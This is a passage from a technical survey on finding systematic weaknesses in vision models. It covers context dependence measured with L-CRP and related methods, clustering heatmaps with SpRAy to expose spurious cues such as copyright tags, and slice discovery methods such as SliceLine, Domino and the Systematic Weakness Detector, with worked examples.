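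The score has to be calculated separately for each class because the same concept can be context for one class and part of the object for another. In the detector YOLOv6, for example, one concept responds to a wavy texture that occurs in the water around boats, the feathers of birds and blankets on beds.

Dreyer and colleagues checked the context scores by altering the backgrounds of objects with noise, grey or random colours. For each concept they measured the background sensitivity, which is the change in the concept's relevance divided by the larger of its relevance before and after the alteration. It is 0 if the relevance stays the same and 1 if it disappears. A good context score should be close to the background sensitivity. They compared L-CRP's heatmaps with two simpler ways of locating a concept, both of which use the network's coarse internal feature maps.

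| Context score computed from | U-Net | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 | Typical distance from sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmaps | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Relevance inside the network | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Activation inside the network | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

L-CRP had the highest correlations in the middle columns for every network, but often by very little. The last column shows its clearest advantage, which is over activation. A channel for spotted skin is active on every giraffe in a picture, so activation counts the other giraffes as context for the one under study, even if the network didn't use them for that detection.

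The correlations are lower for the two segmentation networks, U-Net and DeepLabV3+, than for the two detectors. A correlation of 0.55 means that the context score accounts for only about 30% of the variation in background sensitivity. The score is good enough to suggest which concepts to examine first, but it is a poor substitute for altering the image.

### The frisbee and the surfboard

Dreyer and colleagues noticed that YOLOv6 used concepts for dogs when it detected frisbees. They removed the dog from one photograph with an inpainting network, and the detector then missed the frisbee. They also switched off three dog concepts inside the detector and tested it on unedited photographs. This lowered the score for "frisbee" by about 6% when a dog was present and had no significant effect when no dog was.

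The second experiment shows that the dog concepts affect frisbee detection by more than chance. But a drop of 6% would rarely make the detector miss an obvious frisbee. The frisbee in the photograph may have been a borderline case, or painting out the dog may have removed more than those three concepts.

The detection of surfboards depends on people in a similar way. In the training data, 97% of the images with a surfboard also contain a person, while only 5% of the images with a person contain a surfboard. Switching off concepts for people lowered the score for surfboards more than switching off concepts for surfboards lowered the score for people. In several photographs, the detector missed the surfboard after Dreyer and colleagues switched off only three of the layer's 512 channels.

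The asymmetry makes sense, because people appear in many settings in the training data, so no single setting helps the detector much in recognizing them. It also suggests that testers can look for possible weaknesses with little effort, by counting which classes almost always appear together in the training data and then collecting images of one without the other, such as surfboards leaning against a wall. Dreyer and colleagues did not measure how often the detector misses surfboards in such images, so they found a dependence on context but did not establish a systematic weakness.

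### How the two methods compare

| | Grid saliency | L-CRP |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the image | Replaces the surroundings and restores parts of them | None |
| Cost | 80 to 100 steps per object, each with a forward and a backward pass | One forward and one backward pass, plus a backward pass per concept heatmap |
| Access | Outputs and gradients | Weights, activations and a propagation rule for every kind of layer |
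| Output | One coarse map of sufficient context | A heatmap and a context score for each concept |
| Main assumption | The response to an object on a plain background is a fair guide to real scenes | Each channel is one concept, and relevance shows where the evidence lies |

Grid saliency finds context that is sufficient to restore the network's score, and L-CRP distributes relevance over the context the network used. The results can differ when a scene contains the same evidence twice. If there is a bicycle on each side of a rider and one is enough to restore the score, grid saliency tends to keep one and drop the other, while L-CRP can assign relevance to both. Neither method, as originally used, shows context that counts against the predicted class.

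L-CRP is better for a first look at a large test set because it is faster and indicates which property of the surroundings matters. Grid saliency gives more direct evidence about a single object because it records the network's output when the context is missing.

When a concept is represented by a direction in activation space instead of a single channel, that direction can include some of the background of its training examples, and a context score based on it would partly measure that background. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to locate more than 50 concepts in the activations of seven networks, then tested them on objects pasted onto new backgrounds. The classifiers located street signs about 10% less accurately on road scenes than on backgrounds in general, although signs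 normally stand beside roads. The effect of road scenes was much smaller for most animals, at about 1% for the red fox. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest retraining the classifier on objects with random backgrounds. If it still does worse on some backgrounds, the bias is probably in the network.

### Replacing the surroundings piece by piece

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* that removing all the surroundings at once destroys every relation between the object and its context and makes the network behave abnormally. This criticism applies to grid saliency, whose search starts from an object on a plain background.

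Their own method, PdCR, replaces one small patch at a time with a random piece of another image from the same dataset. It repeats this 50 times for each patch and averages the change in the Dice score within the region of interest. Suppose the score starts at 0.90, and four replacements of the same patch give 0.80, 0.84, 0.90 and 0.82. The changes are −0.10, −0.06, 0 and −0.08, so the average effect is −0.06 and the original patch was helpful. If the average is positive, the original patch was harmful, which grid saliency can't show.

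PdCR needs only the network's outputs, but it has to query the network many times. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 1,024 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so 50 replacements per patch would take 51,200 queries. To save time, PdCR first tries three replacements per patch and drops the patch if none of them changes the score by at least 0.02. If a tenth of the patches remain, the total falls to about 8,200 queries. However, this step can drop a patch that matters only in combination with others, such as part of one of two bicycles. Jiang and colleagues compared PdCR with Seg-Grad-CAM and MiSuRe but not with grid saliency, so it isn't clear whether PdCR or grid saliency measures context better.

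Results from image retrieval, where a network has to find pictures of the same kind of object, support the worry about plain backgrounds. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) replaced everything except the object with grey, then compared only the features from the object's position. Ten networks kept between 28% and 67% of their accuracy. When a search failed, the object's features had typically become more similar to those of objects on plain backgrounds, such as kites in the sky. The network had evidently mixed the grey into its representation of the object.

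The loss isn't entirely an artefact of the grey. When Meivar and Avidan pasted objects into random real scenes instead, accuracy fell for all ten networks, and for eight of them it fell at least as much as with grey. The loss was also much larger for small objects, with the networks keeping on average only 20% of their accuracy for the smallest third of objects, compared with 80% for the largest third. The small objects that Hoyer and colleagues had to exclude may well be the ones that depend most on context.

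### When relying on context is a fault

None of these measurements shows whether the network should use context, and for some classes it has to. *ConceptSeg-R1* (2026) lists camouflaged animals, shadows, industrial defects and medical lesions as things that nobody can identify from their own appearance alone. Riders are similar, because a rider differs from a pedestrian by riding something. A network that ignored the bicycle would have little except posture to distinguish them, so the 22% of saliency on bicycles is reassuring.

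Context also helps with objects that have a distinctive appearance. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, notes that context can help identify a partly hidden object and narrow down where to search. Removing all use of context might therefore make a detector worse at finding half-hidden pedestrians at night.

Some evaluation measures nevertheless treat any use of context as a defect. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks saliency maps for segmentation by hiding the highest-scoring pixels outside the object and counting any change in the object's score as undesired "leakage". If the network uses the bicycle, a map that correctly highlights it will do worse than one that highlights an irrelevant patch of sky. This measure is therefore unsuitable for choosing a method to detect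 dependence on context.

It makes more sense to ask whether the object will appear without its usual context when the system is in use, and whether the network then makes more errors. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, give examples of both outcomes. They used an inpainting network to remove one object at a time from photographs and recorded how often this noticeably changed the segmentation of another class. Removing a plant changed the segmentation of its pot in 50% of cases, often because the network then labelled the pot as a trash can. They consider this harmless, since an empty pot looks rather like a trash can.

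How strongly a network depends on context is a poor guide to how much the dependence matters. Removing a car affected the segmentation of the road in 21% of cases and of the sidewalk in 22%. These figures are lower than the one for pots, but the dependence is far more dangerous, because a self-driving car has to recognise the sidewalk even when the street has no cars on it.

Shetty and colleagues also compared unedited photographs with and without cars. The table gives the IoU for the original network and for one they trained partly on images with objects removed.

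| Network and images | Road | Sidewalk |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 258 images with cars | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Original, 149 images without cars | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Retrained, images with cars | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Retrained, images without cars | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The network performs much worse on streets without cars, a slice that can be described in words, so its dependence on cars is also a systematic weakness. The dependence may not explain the whole gap, because photographs without cars may show more unusual streets, which would be harder for any network. Retraining closed 0.04 of the 0.18 gap for roads and improved sidewalks by 0.06, where the gap was 0.27. The rest could be due to harder images or to the remaining dependence, since removing cars still affected the retrained network in 9% of cases for roads and 14% for sidewalks.

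Unusual surroundings cause errors in current detectors too. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) moved single objects onto other natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. Misses rose by 90% to 227%, while false alarms fell. Average precision, the usual summary score, fell by only 7% to 22%. On the backgrounds that suited the object least, the share of objects that received any roughly correct box fell by 22.5%, but the detector's confidence in the boxes it still proposed fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence cut-off therefore recovers only some of the missed objects.

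Zlotnikov and colleagues sorted about 36,000 objects in unedited photographs into five groups by how strongly each kind of object is associated with its scene. All five detectors did best in the middle group. Compared with that group, they missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical scenes and 8% to 23% more in the most typical ones.

Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow expectations about lighting, scale and position in familiar scenes, which a pasted object then violates. This is plausible for the edited images but less so for the unedited ones, which contain no pasted objects. Typical scenes may simply contain more small and crowded objects, such as bowls and cups in a kitchen. A tester who checks only for objects in odd places could therefore miss a weakness in ordinary ones.

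Another approach is to measure how much context the task itself requires. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) does this for blood vessels by training 160 versions of a network, each able to use a different amount of the image around a pixel. If a version limited to nearby context segments the vessels as well as one with access to more, the task doesn't require the wider context. A network that still depends on distant parts of the image should be examined more closely.

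## Grouping many explanations to find recurring faults

Inspecting heatmaps one at a time can't rule out a recurring fault or show how common it is. Delzer and Bender point out that a flawed network can have sensible heatmaps for many images because those images lack the misleading cue. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag that appears on a fifth of the horse photographs. A tester who looks at five of these photographs at random has a 33% chance of seeing no tag (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If one heatmap highlights a tag, the tester still doesn't know whether this happens in one photograph or in hundreds.

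Hoyer and colleagues combined many heatmaps for Cityscapes by totalling the saliency on each class of surroundings, but this method requires a label for every pixel. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which doesn't require these labels. It sorts the heatmaps of a whole class into groups, which a person then inspects.

### How SpRAy works

SpRAy has six steps:

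1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the class score back to the pixels.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues used 20 by 20 cells, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each heatmap to the k heatmaps most similar to it, where k is roughly the logarithm of the number of images. In a matrix W, the entry wᵢⱼ is 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 if they aren't.
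4. Form the graph Laplacian L = D − W, where D has the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of L, sort them from the smallest up and look for a sudden jump, called the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump is the number of groups.
6. Assign the heatmaps to groups by running a standard clustering algorithm on the eigenvectors, and inspect each group.

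The eigenvalues reveal the number of groups because of a property of the Laplacian. For any list v with one number per heatmap,

v · Lv = Σ over linked pairs of (vᵢ − vⱼ)².

This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the heatmaps fall into two groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, so there are two independent lists for which the sum is zero. L then has two eigenvalues of zero, and with three separate groups it would have three.

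Suppose a class has four heatmaps. A and B are identical and highlight the horse, while C and D are identical and highlight a tag. If each heatmap is linked only to its nearest neighbour, the Laplacian is:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The lists (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have eigenvalue 0, and (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) have eigenvalue 2. The sorted eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 2. They jump after the second value, so there are two groups.

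Real groups are rarely completely separate. If B and C also had a weak link of 0.1, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. The second eigenvalue is no longer zero, but the jump still comes right after it. With many stronger links between the groups, the jump would disappear, and the tester would have to decide how many groups to look at.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local patterns in the image and passes the summary to a linear model. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. Their average precision for horses was almost the same, at 80.5% and 81.6%.

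For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The four groups of heatmaps highlighted different things:

- the horse and its rider
- hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings
- a copyright tag in upright photographs
- the same tag in wide photographs

The tag was on about a fifth of the horse photographs, all from the same online collection. The deep network's heatmaps formed a single group. The photographs also formed a single group, so clustering them without explanations would not have singled out the tag.

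Lapuschkin and colleagues tested whether the tag affected the output by editing it out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. They then pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier labelled the image as a horse.

SpRAy also found a fault in the deep network that manual inspection of all 20 classes had missed. This demonstrates the method's value better than the tag, its best-known result, which people had already found by looking at heatmaps. Photographs had to be square, so the software filled the missing strips by copying pixels from the border. For aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue strips at the top and bottom. SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted these strips. Filling the strips with random noise instead lowered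 the average "aeroplane" score, as did every other alternative the researchers tried, including cropping the photograph.

### Ranking classes and groups by separability

Comparing eigenvalues by eye is feasible for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, therefore score each class by how clearly its heatmaps separate into groups. They represent each heatmap by its entries in the leading eigenvectors and apply Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distances between groups with the spread inside them. In one dimension, the comparison is the ratio

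R = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)² / Σₖ Σ over i in group k of (xᵢ − μₖ)²,

where xᵢ is the position of heatmap i, μₖ is the average of group k and μ is the overall average. If one group lies at 0 and 1 and another at 9 and 10, R is 40.5. If the groups lie at 3 and 4 and at 6 and 7, they are just as compact but closer together, and R is only 4.5. Anders and colleagues average the score over several choices for the number of groups. To rank the groups within a class, they leave out one at a time and see how far the score falls.

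They ran this on VGG-16, the convolutional network in which concept relevance propagation exposed the watermark on safes. Several classes contained groups that depended on something other than the object:

| Class | What the group had in common |
|---|---|
| Laptop | The same lid, drawn from the same angle on a white background |
| Garbage truck | A watermark |
| Carton | Chinese characters across the centre |
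| Mountain bike | A grey border and a watermark |
| Stole | The head of a shop mannequin |
| Swimming trunks | Men's upper bodies |

To check the ranking, Anders and colleagues judged by eye whether classes contained a suspicious feature. The score predicted this well among the 20 highest-scoring classes, but little better than guessing among 63 random classes and the 20 lowest-scoring ones. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a class, but a class with a low score may still contain a suspicious feature.

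The same applies to groups within a class. The two most separable groups of swimming trunks pictures contained valid images that happened to look alike. The group showing men's upper bodies ranked third out of 32, so a tester who looked only at the top group would have missed it.

Anders and colleagues also studied skin lesions and faces, but mainly to test ways of correcting a network. Researchers already knew that the skin images showed coloured plasters next to benign moles. In the face images, the network treated shirt collars as evidence for "male", and the team picked the examples by hand. Neither case shows that the ranking can discover an unknown fault.

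### Clustering concepts instead of pixels

The heatmaps that highlight the tag for the Fisher vector classifier formed two groups, probably because the tag ends up in different places when upright and wide photographs are resized to the same shape. SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it treats the same cue in two places as two different patterns. A cue that can appear anywhere in the image may therefore not form a group at all.

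*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes a version of SpRAy for brain scans that avoids this problem by warping each heatmap to a standard brain, so that a given cell always covers the same anatomy. Street scenes can't be aligned this way because they have no standard layout.

A more general solution is to compare the relevance of channels inside the network. Suppose a network that detects skin cancer bases 80% of its score on a ruler and 20% on the lesion in each of two photographs:

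| Photograph | Left | Centre | Right | Ruler channel | Lesion channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler on the left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ruler on the right | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The two heatmaps have a cosine similarity of only 0.06, but the channel relevances have a similarity of 1. SpRAy would therefore group the photographs if it used the channel relevances, but not if it used the heatmaps.

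Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, found this pattern in a real network for skin cancer. When they kept only the highest relevance in each channel, discarding its position, photographs with rulers formed a group. The same photographs were scattered throughout the map of ordinary heatmaps. Photographs in which the researchers had added a black circle around the lesion formed a group with either method, because the circle was always in the same place.

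The best layer for grouping explanations depends on the cue. Anders and colleagues found that laptops and mountain bikes separated most clearly at the pixels, while swimming trunks did so in an intermediate layer. A tester who doesn't know what to look for has to try several layers, which multiplies the number of groups to inspect.

Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX) also group images by channel relevance, but they describe each group by its average. The average lists the channels and their relevance, so a tester can see, for example, that one typical strategy relies mostly on the ruler and a little on the lesion. An image far from every average is an unusual case worth looking at.

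Some methods group channels instead of images. Pahde and colleagues compared channels by how their relevance varied across images, and a few channels for rulers and a bluish tint stood apart from the rest. The DORA method needs no dataset. For each unit, it generates an image that strongly activates that unit, and it treats two units as similar if they respond to each other's images.

These methods find different artefacts. On chest X-rays that the researchers had brightened for one diagnosis, the brightness wasn't clear in the map of channels, but SpRAy and PCX both detected it. Every artefact in the study showed up with at least one method. But Pahde and colleagues knew which artefacts were present and had inserted several themselves, so the study is weaker evidence that a tester would recognise an unfamiliar one.

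Clustering activations without relevance scores seems less promising, because a strong activation need not affect the output. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplanes in a training set and looked for outliers among the network's activations. The outlier scores identified the patched images no better than chance. They were perfect when the patch was on other objects mislabelled as aeroplanes, probably because those images otherwise had little in common with aeroplanes. The researchers did not run SpRAy on the same images, so the experiment doesn't show how much relevance scores would have helped.

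### Having a language model name the groups

SpRAy produces unnamed groups, and someone has to work out what the members of each group share. Pahde and colleagues see promise in using large pretrained models to label a network's units automatically, as SemanticLens does by matching units to words.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) looks for unexpected associations in models that process images and text by using a language model to name features of the images themselves. One model writes a caption for every image, and a language model extracts the things mentioned in it, such as "smartphone" or "brick wall". A clustering step merges different expressions for the same thing. The resulting table records which features each image contains, and the method uses it to look for features that the model under test wrongly associates with a class.

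*SPELUNKA* groups caption words rather than explanations, but a tester could combine its table with SpRAy. If "ruler" appeared in 90% of the captions for one group of heatmaps and 5% of the other captions, it would be an obvious name for the group. This would work only for features that the captions mention, and a caption for an aeroplane photograph is unlikely to mention strips of copied border pixels and may well leave out a small copyright tag. The name would also describe what the images share, which isn't necessarily what the network uses.

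### What grouping can miss

Colour and brightness are difficult for SpRAy because they have no separate location in the image. If a network recognises a digit by its colour, the heatmap can still highlight the digit's shape. Anders and colleagues tested this on each of the ten digits in turn by colouring 20% of that digit's images and training a network on the result. They kept separate relevance values for red, green and blue, which many heatmaps merge. SpRAy separated the coloured images clearly for six digits. It gave no warning for the digit 8, although the network often mistook other digits for an 8 when they had the same colour.

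The third step can miss very small groups. With 1,000 images, SpRAy links each heatmap to about seven others. If only five images share a cue, each can link to at most four others in its group, so at least three of its links must go to images outside it. These outside links make the group harder to detect from the eigenvalues. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggled in their tests, where some groups had only eight training images.

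SpRAy also finds no separate group if the network uses the same cue for every image. If all the horses had a tag in the same corner, their heatmaps would form one group. A person looking at that group would probably notice the tag, but the eigenvalues and the separability score would not draw attention to it.

The most serious gap for finding systematic weaknesses concerns failures that leave the pattern of the heatmap unchanged. Suppose a detector requires a score of 0.5 to report a pedestrian:

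| Pedestrian | Relevance of head | Relevance of legs | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In daylight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Found |
| In the dark | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Missed |

In both cases, two thirds of the relevance is on the head. Pahde and colleagues compare heatmaps using cosine similarity, which does not depend on overall strength and equals 1 here. The two pedestrians would therefore end up in the same group, although the detector misses one of them. The same is likely to happen whenever the network relies on the right evidence but detects too little of it, as with subtle fractures or distant pedestrians.

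### Decision strategies and error groups

SpRAy groups images by how the network reaches its output, not by whether the output is right. The groups with the copyright tag illustrate the difference well. When Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the horse photographs by whether they had a tag, the Fisher vector classifier found considerably more of the horses with one. The following numbers are invented but show the same pattern:

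| Horse photographs | Number | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a tag | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| Without a tag | 400 | 116 | 29% |
| All | 500 | 120 | 24% |

If a tester calculated the error rate of each SpRAy group, the tagged photographs would have one of the lowest. The errors are among the horses without a tag. *SpurLens* (2025) reports that models that process images and text also misclassify images much more often when the usual cue is missing, although the effect varies greatly between classes.

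The tag can also cause false alarms, but only on tagged photographs of something else. PASCAL VOC has few if any of these, so a tester would have to add tags to other photographs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the car.

Some groups reflect cues that hardly affect the output. Anders and colleagues pasted suspicious features onto every image in a validation set and tested uncorrected networks on them. The jigsaw-piece pattern made accuracy collapse, but the watermark from the garbage-truck images made little difference, even though it had formed a distinct group. Pahde and colleagues note that an unusual group may also reflect a valid strategy that the network rarely needs, which only an expert in the subject can judge.

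To determine whether a group of explanations points to a systematic weakness, a tester has to describe what its members share, label the whole test set for that property, and compare the error rates on images with and without it.

Error rates can also mislead without explanations. Both of the classifiers that Lapuschkin and colleagues compared found a larger share of the horses in photographs with hurdles than in those without, but the heatmaps suggest that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. The deep network used the horse and the rider's knees, and probably did better on the photographs with hurdles because they tended to show the horse from the front in mid-jump. Collecting photographs of horses without hurdles would be a sensible way to address the Fisher vector classifier's weakness, but for the deep network, photographs of horses in other poses would make more sense.

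## Searching for groups of images on which a model fails

Slice discovery methods start from a model's errors instead of its explanations and search directly for groups of images on which the model has a high error rate. The hard part is making sure that the images in a group also share something people can describe.

### Searching a table of attributes

The search is easiest when the test data come as a table, with one row per test case, columns for attributes such as the time of day, and a final column for the model's error. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, define a slice as a combination of attribute values, such as "at night" and "partly hidden". They give each slice S the score

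score(S) = α · (e_S / e − 1) − (1 − α) · (n / |S| − 1).

Here e_S is the error rate in the slice, e is the error rate over all n cases, and |S| is the number of cases in the slice. The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice, with α setting the balance. The whole dataset always scores 0, and the search keeps only slices with a positive score. The detector from the earlier example, which missed 500 of 10,000 pedestrians, gives these scores:

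| Slice | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden at night | 400 | 40% | −8.5 | 5.5 |
| At night | 2,000 | 10.8% | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the half-hidden pedestrians score below zero because their miss rate is 8 times the average but the dataset is 25 times as large as the slice. Sagadeeva and Boehm gave error a weight of 0.95 in most of their experiments. At that setting the narrower description scores higher, which is the right result because the detector does not miss pedestrians in plain view at night unusually often.

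The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes. SliceLine starts with single attributes, then tries pairs and larger combinations, skipping any that cannot be among the K worst slices. This works because adding a condition never increases the number of cases or errors in a slice, although it can raise or lower the error rate.

With 10,000 pedestrians, for example, the minimum slice size is 100. If only 80 of them are construction workers, the search can skip construction workers at night, construction workers in dark clothing and every other subgroup of construction workers. It can also rule out slices with too few errors. If the model misses only 20 of the 5,000 pedestrians in plain view by day, a subgroup containing all 20 would still have a negative score at α = 0.95, whatever its size.

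The search skips only slices that cannot qualify, so it finds the true K worst slices among those that combine up to a set number of attributes. On a computer cluster, it searched a table of 192 million rows for combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes. Strongly correlated columns make the search much harder, and for several datasets Sagadeeva and Boehm stopped at three or four attributes.

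*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced SliceLine's predecessor Slice Finder, notes that a search over many slices will find some that look bad by chance. If a detector misses 5% of pedestrians regardless of their attributes, about 4 in every 1,000 slices of 100 pedestrians will still have a miss rate of 12% or more. Slice Finder uses statistical tests to filter out such slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm consider false discoveries unlikely when slices have to be large and a person checks the results. That seems reasonable for a few dozen broad slices, but not for thousands of narrow ones.

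### Clusters of images without attributes

For photographs without such a table, three well-known methods use embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent images inside a network. Similar images tend to have similar embeddings, so if the images a model gets wrong cluster together, they may share a visible property.

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, take the embeddings from the last hidden layer of the network under test, together with its loss on each image, which measures how wrong it was. They look for the region with the highest average loss. An image with embedding xᵢ gets the weight

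kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0),

which is 1 at the centre μ and falls to 0 with distance, more quickly if τ is large. The search adjusts μ and τ to maximise

Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on image i. Without the minimum total weight S, the region would shrink to the single worst image. For vision models, S was 2% of the number of images. Much smaller regions had no visible theme, and much larger ones took in too much. To find another region, the method lowers the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

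Spotlight found five regions when applied to a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces. They contained mostly faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly covered, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The search had no labels for age, race or pose, so people had to look at the images in each region to work out what they had in common.

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, describes its groups in words. For photographs it uses embeddings from CLIP, the model that places images and text in a common space. It assumes that every image belongs to one of several hidden slices, each with its own typical embeddings, correct labels and predictions. The algorithm then fits the slices to the data by maximising

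Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ its correct label, ŷᵢ the model's prediction and P(j) the share of images in slice j. The exponent γ sets how much errors count compared with appearance. Suppose the detector misses 10% of the pedestrians in slice A and 80% of those in slice B, and a missed pedestrian looks equally typical of both equally large slices. If γ is 0, the odds are even. If γ is 1, they are 8 to 1 in favour of B, and if γ is 2, they are 64 to 1. A high γ therefore produces groups with similar errors, but their images may have little else in common.

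Domino describes a slice by averaging the slice's embeddings, subtracting the average for the most common class and picking the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. Subtracting the class average keeps Domino from describing a slice of missed pedestrians simply as "pedestrian".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 combinations of a dataset, a model and at least one known weak slice. It identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But for slices caused by a spurious correlation, sorting the images by correct and predicted label worked better than Domino's mixture model. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known slices, so a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that a model has no weaknesses.

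They also compared CLIP's embeddings with those of the network under test, which Spotlight uses. On natural images, the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked images that belonged in it was almost 15 percentage points higher with CLIP's embeddings. The gap was much smaller for spurious correlations, probably because a network that relies on a cue also has to represent it.

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), Jain, Lawrence and colleagues also use CLIP embeddings but look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to separate the images the model got right from those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the SVM's boundary points from easy images to hard ones. If the SVM also separates new images well, the errors follow a consistent pattern.

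The method ranks captions along the same direction. To isolate what a specific caption c, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", adds to a more general caption r, such as "a photo of a person", it uses the normalized difference (c − r)/‖c − r‖.

Jain and colleagues trained a network to distinguish old from young faces on data with too few old women and young men. These two groups made up 33% of the dataset but 89% of the images their method flagged as likely errors. In another experiment, they removed most examples of one subclass from each of 20 classes, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. For 80% of the classes, the method ranked the caption for the reduced subclass as the hardest. This task was easier than Domino's because the method had only five captions to choose from, rather than thousands of phrases.

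If a detector misses both children by day and adults at night, a single direction per class gives only one straight boundary, which may fit neither group well.

| Method | Input | Objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SliceLine | Attributes and errors | High error rate in a large enough slice | The K worst combinations of attributes |
| Spotlight | The tested network's embeddings and losses | Highest average loss in a region | A weight for each image, no description |
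| Domino | CLIP embeddings, labels and predictions | Groups alike in appearance and errors | Several groups, with phrases |
| Support vector machine | CLIP embeddings and errors | Linear boundary between right and wrong | One direction per class, with captions |

### Labelling images for the operational design domain

Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that a safety engineer needs weaknesses expressed in the terms of the operational design domain (ODD). Their Systematic Weakness Detector creates the missing table of attributes and then searches it with SliceLine. It has five steps:

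1. Experts list the dimensions that matter and the possible values of each. For pedestrians these include age, skin colour, clothing colour and whether the person is partly hidden.
2. CLIP assigns a value to every test case by comparing the image with a text for each value. For street scenes, it sees only a cropped image of one pedestrian.
3. A person checks 60 examples of each value to estimate how often the label is right.
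4. SliceLine searches the table twice, with the observed error rates and with rates corrected for wrong labels.
5. The software merges the two lists, removes duplicates and discards slices whose labels are too unreliable.

The search covers single attributes and pairs of attributes, and it counts errors per pedestrian. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises earlier work on detection and segmentation for calculating errors over whole images. Its method proposes patterns around individual objects and tests their effect statistically.

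### Correcting for wrong labels

Wrong labels usually make a weak slice look stronger than it is, because they mix in images that the model handles well. Suppose a model fails on 33% of the people CLIP labels as wearing a hat and on 5% of the others. The label "hat" is right 70% of the time and "no hat" is right 95% of the time. If a is the error rate for people who really wear hats and b is the rate for those who don't, then

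0.33 = 0.70a + 0.30b and 0.05 = 0.05a + 0.95b.

The solution is a = 0.46 and b = 0.03, so the true weakness is considerably worse than the observed 33%. In general, if p and q are the precisions of the label and of its absence, and e₊ and e₋ are the observed error rates with and without the label, the corrected rate is

a = (q · e₊ − (1 − p) · e₋) / (p + q − 1).

With the numbers above, this is (0.95 × 0.33 − 0.30 × 0.05) / 0.65 = 0.46.

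The calculation assumes that the tested model's errors are independent of CLIP's. The model must fail equally often on hat wearers whom CLIP recognised and on those it overlooked, and the same must hold for people without hats. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true. A pedestrian in deep shadow, for instance, may be difficult for both CLIP and the detector. Their full formula has extra terms for this dependence, but estimating them takes a lot of manual labelling, so the software leaves them out.

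If p + q is 1, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible, because the label gives no information about whether the person wears a hat. If p + q is only slightly above 1, the correction turns small differences in the observed rates into large ones.

The software estimates the precision for a pair of attributes by multiplying the precisions of the two single attributes, because checking every pair by hand would take too long. This assumes that CLIP's mistakes on one attribute are unrelated to its mistakes on the other.

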